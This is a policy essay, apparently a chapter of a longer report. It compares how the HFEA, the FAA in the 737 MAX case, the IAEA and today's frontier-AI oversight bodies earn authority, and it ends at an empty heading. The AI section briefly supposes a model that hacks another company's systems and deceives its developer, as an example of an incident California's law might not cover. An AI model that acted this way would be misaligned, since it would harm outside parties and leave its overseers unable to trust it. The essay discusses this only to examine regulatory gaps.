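Early legislation helped the HFEA because MPs settled the main moral question before scientists could grow embryos to the 14-day limit, and before the regulator had made any controversial decisions. The HFEA could then point to a vote that its opponents had lost. Even so, Parliament acted twelve years after the first IVF birth, and in 1985 a ban looked likely. In the GM debate, the government asked people whether they wanted the food only after it was in the shops.

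The fourteen-day limit made this bargain easy to explain and enforce. But it had no practical effect until about 2016, so its long record is less impressive than it looks. If Parliament extends the limit, opponents will say they were right to warn of a slippery slope, while supporters can answer that Parliament also set the original limit.

The lay members' contribution is hard to judge. Most of the public probably could not have named one of them. They probably made it harder to dismiss the HFEA as a scientists' club, but they did not reassure people who thought the government had excluded opponents of embryo research.

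Benefits to patients seem to have mattered more. They helped to win the vote in 1990, and naming two diseases in the hybrids poll led a majority of respondents to support the research. But benefits alone cannot explain why the HFEA kept its authority after the hybrid research failed.

GM crops were also harder to avoid, which complicates the comparison. People who disapproved of IVF or embryo research could live their whole lives without taking part, as the Warnock committee had intended. But shoppers could not easily avoid an unlabelled GM ingredient, and an organic farmer could not keep out a neighbour's pollen. An equally well-designed authority for GM crops would therefore have needed much more public support to do the same job.

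## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Britain's embryo authority, which consulted the public before its hardest decisions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, hardly ever consulted the public when it approved an aircraft. Passengers had no say in whether a design was safe, and few asked for one. The FAA's authority came from output legitimacy, because American airliners almost never crashed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that one passenger had died on American airlines in more than ten years. Worldwide, there was one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

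The airline accident record is much better evidence of safety than a nuclear regulator can offer, because airlines make millions of flights a year. But it covers the whole fleet, so it is weak evidence about a new model. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice in well under a million flights, a rate at least five times the worldwide average.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply and how it will prove that the design meets them. The manufacturer then does the tests and calculations. For each rule, somebody with the FAA's authority has to make a "finding" that the design complies.

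A company that modifies an existing design can apply to amend the old certificate, and the parts that the changes do not affect can stay under older rules. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, so the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules from the following half-century. The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern system for displaying faults and ranking them by urgency, because Boeing argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive.

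### Why Boeing's employees act for the FAA

Boeing's own employees make many of the findings, working in a company unit that represents the FAA. The FAA calls this form of delegated oversight Organization Designation Authorization. The agency used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers and deal with them directly. Under the newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them. By the time of the MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

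The main argument for delegation is that the engineers who built a new system know it best. The AEC's lawyers made a similar case in 1956 for keeping reactor regulation close to reactor design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate. The FAA also has far too few staff to do all the work itself. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing so would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

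### MCAS during certification

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

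Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed any. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) uses company records to reconstruct what followed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to this.

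MCAS was originally meant for sharp turns at high speed, and could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move it by up to 2.5 degrees. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

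Some of Boeing's representatives spotted the danger. In 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly, but those concerns stayed inside Boeing.

Nobody at the FAA assessed the final version of MCAS as a whole. The international panel found that Boeing had spread information about the system across many documents and had not consistently updated its safety analysis after the redesign. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year.

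### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than twenty times. The same malfunction had begun on that plane the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people and brought the total to 346.

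Boeing's defenders pointed to mistakes by the pilots and airlines. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and the photographs its mechanic supplied of the sensor repair turned out to show a different plane. But such mistakes explain less about the Ethiopian Airlines crash, since American pilots had praised that airline's training. Boeing had also kept the existence of MCAS from the Lion Air crew.

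After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but the order did not mention MCAS. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate became public only a year later, at a congressional hearing. The AEC had also withheld its most alarming accident figures, but the FAA's estimate concerned planes that were already carrying passengers.

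### Foreign regulators stop taking the FAA's word

Aviation regulators normally rely heavily on the authority in the manufacturer's country, because repeating all its work would be slow and expensive. After the second crash, many of them grounded the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA.

| Date in March 2019 | Authority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Grounded the MAX |
| 11 | United States | The FAA told other regulators that the plane was still airworthy |
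| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union, among others | Banned or suspended flights |
| 12 | United States | The FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane |
| 13 | Canada | Banned flights, citing satellite data that suggested a link between the crashes |
| 13 | United States | The FAA grounded the plane a few hours later |

The first regulators to act had little evidence beyond two similar crashes of a new model, so the FAA could fairly say that it was waiting for data. They also had less to lose by grounding the plane, since they didn't have to worry about Boeing's factories. But their judgement proved correct, and the FAA had to change its position.

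The European Union Aviation Safety Agency then insisted on its own review of the design and would not delegate approval of Boeing's changes to the FAA. When the FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, the European agency was satisfied with the American-led review but had not yet lifted its own ban, according to Fortune (2020). It lifted the ban in January 2021. The FAA acknowledged that foreign authorities "must take their own actions". Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023, though by then trade disputes made it hard to tell how much of the delay was about safety.

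AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the international panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. The FAA lost only part of that primacy, since other regulators still accept much of its work.

### What the two inquiries found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for eighteen months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Its Democratic staff accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" resulting from regulatory capture. They identified four cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests, although some of these failures broke no rule. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of such employees who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

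In a draft internal survey of FAA staff, 49 per cent of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 34 per cent said fear of retribution was one reason employees kept quiet. The inquiry also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another plane, the 787.

The FAA had set up the international panel itself, with members from nine other aviation authorities, NASA and the FAA. The panel found that the FAA office supervising Boeing had too few specialists and that some of its engineers had limited experience with the key technology. It also warned that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety, because the rules cannot anticipate all the ways complex systems interact. The House inquiry went further and took two crashes of an aircraft that Boeing and the FAA considered compliant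 as proof that the regulatory system was broken.

### The 2020 Act and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it cannot delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also bars companies from interfering with those employees' work.

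The first aircraft to go through the full process was the 737 MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) mentions new requirements for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors. The Act set a deadline after which new planes would need a modern crew-alerting system, but in 2022 Congress exempted the remaining MAX models in return for other safety improvements. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) notes that the MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system.

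On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the plug in the factory to reach damaged rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

Since 2019 the FAA itself had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, including the plane with the missing bolts, so delegation cannot explain why the final check missed them. FAA inspectors could not see behind the finished cabin wall. The agency's head, Michael Whitaker, later told senators that it had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The Kemeny commission had found the same habit at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1979.

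The FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. It later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations around that time, according to Fortune (2025). This was a tiny sum for Boeing, but the production limit restricted its main source of income. An expert panel required by the 2020 Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its FAA unit, which reduced but did not eliminate opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members.

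### Delegation restored

The FAA took back only some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. It withdrew Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, but employees in the Boeing unit that did the delegated work could still make findings about designs. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authority for three years.

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some planes in alternate weeks, which let the agency compare the results (FAA 2025). The FAA found similar production quality whoever did the checks, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the task of issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 planes to Boeing (FAA 2026). *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk 2026) reports that the monthly production limit had also risen to 47.

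The comparison was a sensible test of routine work, but Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching, and eight months of data would probably not reveal a rare lapse. The better argument for the change is that it lets government inspectors spend more time on earlier stages of production, where somebody might have noticed the missing bolts. The transportation department's inspector general is now examining how the FAA supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

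### Was delegation the fault?

The House inquiry concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The people who had to decide whether to delay Boeing's most important product depended on the company for their salaries and promotions. Several of them had information about MCAS that was relevant to the FAA, but the inquiry found no evidence that they shared it with the agency.

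The Joint Authorities Technical Review argued that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is adequately involved. On this reading, the FAA lacked the staff and knowledge to supervise Boeing properly. The panel's recommendations did not address whether the American system was desirable in general, so its support for delegation was limited.

Ending delegation would not have been enough, because the FAA also made serious mistakes in work it had not delegated. Its officials agreed to remove MCAS from the manual and let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. The dispute over lightning protection also suggests that an FAA engineer who objected to MCAS might have had no more success than Boeing's representatives did.

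But weak supervision and delegation are hard to separate as explanations. Engineers who rarely make findings themselves gradually lose the ability to check other people's, and an agency short of experts has to delegate even more. The panel hinted at this problem when it recommended that the FAA have enough experienced staff that it could choose to keep work in-house. Weak supervision explains more of the MAX disaster than delegation alone, but delegation on this scale made good supervision much harder.

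### Did the public lose trust?

People became wary of the MAX but kept flying. US airlines carried about 925 million passengers in 2019, roughly 4 per cent more than in 2018, although the MAX was grounded from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, 57 per cent of Americans, after being reminded of the MAX's safety problems, said they would be unlikely to fly on one. The reminder probably increased that figure. After the door plug failure, the travel site Kayak reported that use of its filter for avoiding the MAX had risen fifteenfold, but the number of travellers using it may still have been small.

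Confidence in flying also held up fairly well. In an AP-NORC poll in early 2024, soon after the door plug failure, 71 per cent of Americans considered air travel safe. That fell to 64 per cent in February 2025, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people. The FAA runs air traffic control, so this accident also reflected on the agency, though in a different role.

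None of these figures measures trust in the FAA, and most passengers have probably never thought about who certifies their plane. At the National Academies workshop, Wellock said that airlines had regained public trust only through long periods without major accidents. The FAA benefits from the same record even if passengers have no opinion of it. The people who examined its work most closely after the crashes, including foreign regulators, members of Congress and the victims' families, were much less forgiving.

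## The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects nuclear sites around the world to check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. It has about 180 member countries. The foreign authorities that grounded the 737 MAX could ignore the FAA's advice because each controlled its own airspace, but the IAEA controls no territory and has no police. If a government turns the inspectors away, the agency can do little except report the refusal.

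The IAEA needs the consent of governments first, because they signed the treaties that let inspectors in, they elect most of the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, and they can leave. Ordinary people have none of these powers, and some never chose the government that consents on their behalf. The board meets in private, and most people hear about the agency's work from the press or from their own government, which may have reasons to praise or attack the agency.

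### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at international control was far more ambitious than the IAEA, and it failed. In March 1946 a group led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The group thought inspection alone would not be enough.

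Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that his version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not block its own punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union replied with a plan that kept the veto and required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

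The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their lead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined".

They conclude that public opinion had a real influence on American policy but was poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit himself to international control before his secretary of state had sought any concessions from Moscow in return. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. The next month 67 per cent liked the idea of the major powers agreeing never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per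 cent supported control through the Security Council, which would have had to enforce such an agreement. In February 1946, news of Soviet spies made people more afraid of losing the secret and less willing to cooperate.

A better-informed American public would probably not have saved the plan, because an international body needs the consent of every major power. The Soviet public had no influence, since Stalin largely decided atomic policy himself.

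### The bargain

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries would keep their own mines and reactors, and a new agency would help them use nuclear technology if they let it check that they were not using the help to make weapons. The IAEA opened in 1957. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich describes the speech as partly an attempt to legitimise a risky technology and turn the public's attention away from the bomb. She also points out that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

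The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, extended the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument that this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. In 1946 the Soviet Union had seen the Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

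The IAEA thus has a dual mandate, and Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, ask whether other agencies could copy it. It only partly resembles the mandate of the American Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed the reactors it promoted. The IAEA does not issue licenses. Its inspectors look for diversion to weapons, and national regulators remain responsible for safety. The IAEA also gains its members' consent through promotion. Many members have no reactors but want help with cancer treatment or crop pests, and an agency that only policed them would have much less to offer.

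The two tasks can still conflict, because civilian help may also serve a weapons programme. In 2014 the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. But a government that already wanted a bomb would have good reason to ask for that help, so the help may not have encouraged the pursuit of weapons.

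### How inspectors check a government's claims

Inspection starts with accounts. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 300. It should have 400 left, so inspectors weigh and measure what is there. If they find 390, someone has to explain the difference.

Inspectors cannot tell from accounts alone whether nuclear material has been diverted from a large plant. If a factory handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its books could be wrong by 80 kilograms without anyone cheating, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also review the plant's design, install cameras, and put seals on containers that nobody should open between visits. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths too, because microscopic particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owners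 admit.

These methods give people who distrust a government a reason to believe or doubt its claims. The agency's staff report their findings to the board, which can find a country in "non-compliance" and refer it to the UN Security Council, which decides on any punishment. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the council needs nine votes and no veto to take binding action.

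### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha without finding anything seriously wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. The agency's inspectors found a huge secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks taking enrichment equipment away.

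The earlier inspectors had checked mainly what Iraq declared, as the rules required. But the agency had inspected Iraq for years without noticing its weapons programme, so it could hardly claim that the system worked.

Governments responded by giving the agency more power. In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a country declares much more and lets inspectors into more places at short notice. More than 140 countries now have one in force. It helped the IAEA that governments had written the weak rules themselves, and that without the agency they would have known even less about their neighbours. But the protocol is voluntary, and Rost notes that the most worrying countries can refuse it.

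### The findings before the 2003 war

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. At the time, the American and British governments were claiming that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of such a revival. He also said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

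Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. The agency's failure in Iraq before 1991 made the charge sound reasonable. The United States and its allies invaded that week. In 2004 the American-led search team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The IAEA had been right, and in 2005 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with ElBaradei. Being right improved its reputation but had given it no power over its strongest member. Most Americans had heard its findings alongside their own government's dismissal of them, and had no way to check who was correct.

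### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* recounts. Iran then suspended cooperation. It later let inspectors visit undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks started, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

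The agency also lost track of Iran's most sensitive material. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks. At that level, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of that isotope as enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for about ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

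The board put off referring the case to the Security Council for more than a year. In November 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand a full account of the stock, according to Radio Farda (2025). On 9 September 2026, more than six months after American and Israeli strikes began a second war, it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer the case. Russia, China and Niger voted against both resolutions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any action and have joined Iran in calling the referral legally baseless.

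Iran complains that its enemies attacked sites under IAEA inspection and then blamed Iran for the disruption. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* reports that its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, called the disruption a "pretext" for the resolution. The complaint is partly fair, since inspectors cannot safely enter a wrecked plant in a war. But the original finding came before the bombing, and the damage does not prevent Iran from declaring what it knows about its uranium.

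On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and it urged "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It did not accuse Iran of diverting any. Two days later Gharibabadi refused access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) adds that he suspected the inspections were meant to show how well American weapons had worked.

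That suspicion revives the problem of 1946, when the Soviet Union saw inspection as a way to identify targets for attack. Other governments may now reasonably wonder whether declaring a site protects it or makes it a target. Still, Iran says it is meeting its obligations, which is different from denying the IAEA's right to impose them.

### The exemption for nuclear-armed states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that they offer. The same five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so any of them can veto action against an ally. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. In 2025 Israel, which almost everyone believes has nuclear weapons, bombed Iran, which had signed it.

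Other countries have objected to this inequality for decades. Brazil announced in 2008 that it would not accept tighter inspections until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty usually cite governments' continued membership as consent, but it is weak evidence that those governments think the rules are fair, because leaving would invite suspicion, sanctions and perhaps an attack. Members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote in 1995, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. Countries without a bomb also benefit if their neighbours do not have one. The Additional Protocol is better evidence, because countries could refuse it with much less risk and most accepted it. This suggests that they accept the inspectors more readily than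 the privileges of the nuclear powers.

### Rating the agency

Rost rates the IAEA separately on six criteria, using a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. Three of the criteria bear most directly on its authority.

| Criterion | Question | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it justify decisions publicly in terms that those bound by them could reasonably accept? | Adequate | Nearly all countries have consented, but enforcement is uneven and political |
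| Accountability | Do information, debate and judgment all work, with an independent forum and real enforcement? | Strong | Inspectors make physical measurements, and the board can refer violations |
| Non-domination | Can those affected effectively challenge decisions? | Strained | The nuclear powers deny others weapons that they keep, and they dominate enforcement |

The accountability rating is hard to accept after the last two years. Rost describes accountability as strained when enforcement authority is limited or information depends on self-reporting, and both now apply in Iran. Like the FDA's rating, it also largely leaves out who holds the agency itself to account. The evidence for legitimacy is mostly that governments signed treaties, but the question is whether those governments and the people they govern have been given good reasons to accept the agency's authority.

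Rost acknowledges that one person devised the criteria and made all the ratings, so other analysts might disagree. The study covers only six cases, includes the IAEA as a possible model for governing AI, and judges institutions' design more than their performance.

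## The bodies that oversee frontier AI today

Officials who test frontier AI in London and Washington see the most capable models only with the permission of the companies that build them. They have no equivalent of the treaty Iran had signed, which the IAEA could cite when Iran turned inspectors away. The European Union and California have passed binding laws, and since October 2026 a presidential task force has coordinated American policy.

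| Body | Legal basis | Power over companies | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own | None; it tests models by agreement | The technology secretary |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Set up inside the Commerce Department | None; it tests models by agreement | The commerce secretary and, increasingly, the White House |
| EU AI Office | AI Act, 2024 | Can demand access, order changes and withdraw a model; the Commission can fine its maker | The European Commission |
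| California's emergency services office and attorney general | Senate Bill 53, 2025 | The office receives incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | The governor appoints the office's head; voters elect the attorney general |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision, October 2026 | None of its own | The president and his chief of staff |

### The British and American testing institutes

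Britain founded its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test whether they can get models to help with hacking or making weapons, and study how people might lose control of them. In 2024 the Labour government promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but it had not passed a law by autumn 2026. The institute therefore cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or fine anyone. It is also part of the department that tries to attract AI investment to Britain, and a minister could change the institute's priorities at any time.

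President Biden's administration set up the American centre, which in December 2024 published tests of OpenAI's o1 model jointly with the British institute. President Trump's administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August Congress began asking why.

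In October a news website reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* recounts. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now play down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which would help it. But outsiders have very little reason to believe a testing body that doesn't publish its results and isn't independent of politicians.

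The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, started a separate scheme for testing models. Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the electronic spying agency, decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of how well they can hack. The order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licensing.

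Some of this secrecy is sensible, since publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers. But it also prevents the public from learning where the threshold lies or what officials found in models above it. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon might not meet it.

### Binding law in Europe and California

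The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. In August 2026 the Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or hire independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. The Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in court.

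No other body in the table has such clear authority to stop the sale of a model. But the powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how readily the Commission will use them. The Office also has something like a dual mandate, because its other units support AI research and encourage European companies to adopt the technology.

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the Act. Their role was consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Independent experts wrote the text, and model developers had separate workshops with them, which gave the companies better access than other participants. Meta still refused to sign the code. Companies send their detailed safety reports to the Office in confidence, so the public has to rely on the Office to read them properly.

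California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

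*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, but waiting may lead to serious harm. California therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

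So far California has relied more on trusting AI developers than on checking their claims. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Ziosi and her co-authors say the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anybody, the incident might not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

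The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Experts also move between the companies and their overseers. One of the Carnegie writers now works at Anthropic and another at the emergency office, while one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid because the field has so few specialists, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell who is overseeing whom.

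### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a federal task force to coordinate AI policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes Clayton as a long-time Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members.

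The other members include Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Michael is a former senior Uber executive and Kupor a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, but Trump has been able to dismiss Ferguson at will since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

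Trump told the Force to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans. This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate, except that the Force has no licensing power. Clayton doesn't accept that the two aims conflict. He told the Wall Street Journal that being first would help the country deal with the risks, especially those from its adversaries.

Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force has 120 days to report on the risks, the opportunities and the role of the federal government, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. The Force will also examine how people report AI hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This examination could be the most useful part of the Force's work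 if California's definition of an incident is too narrow.

The promised consultation covers consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This is a much wider range than the Atomic Energy Commission listened to in the 1950s. But the promise does not oblige the Force to meet these groups in public, answer their objections or change its conclusions. Unless it chooses to do so, they will at most have a chance to give their views.

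The administration has put more visible effort into persuasion. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that he had proposed the term to allay concerns about the technology, and that in November he said the SEC would soon make it mandatory. The choice is stranger than Britain's narrow definition of "genetic modification", because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for the kind of machine that worries them most. Most publications have declined to use the new name, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

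### The White House accord

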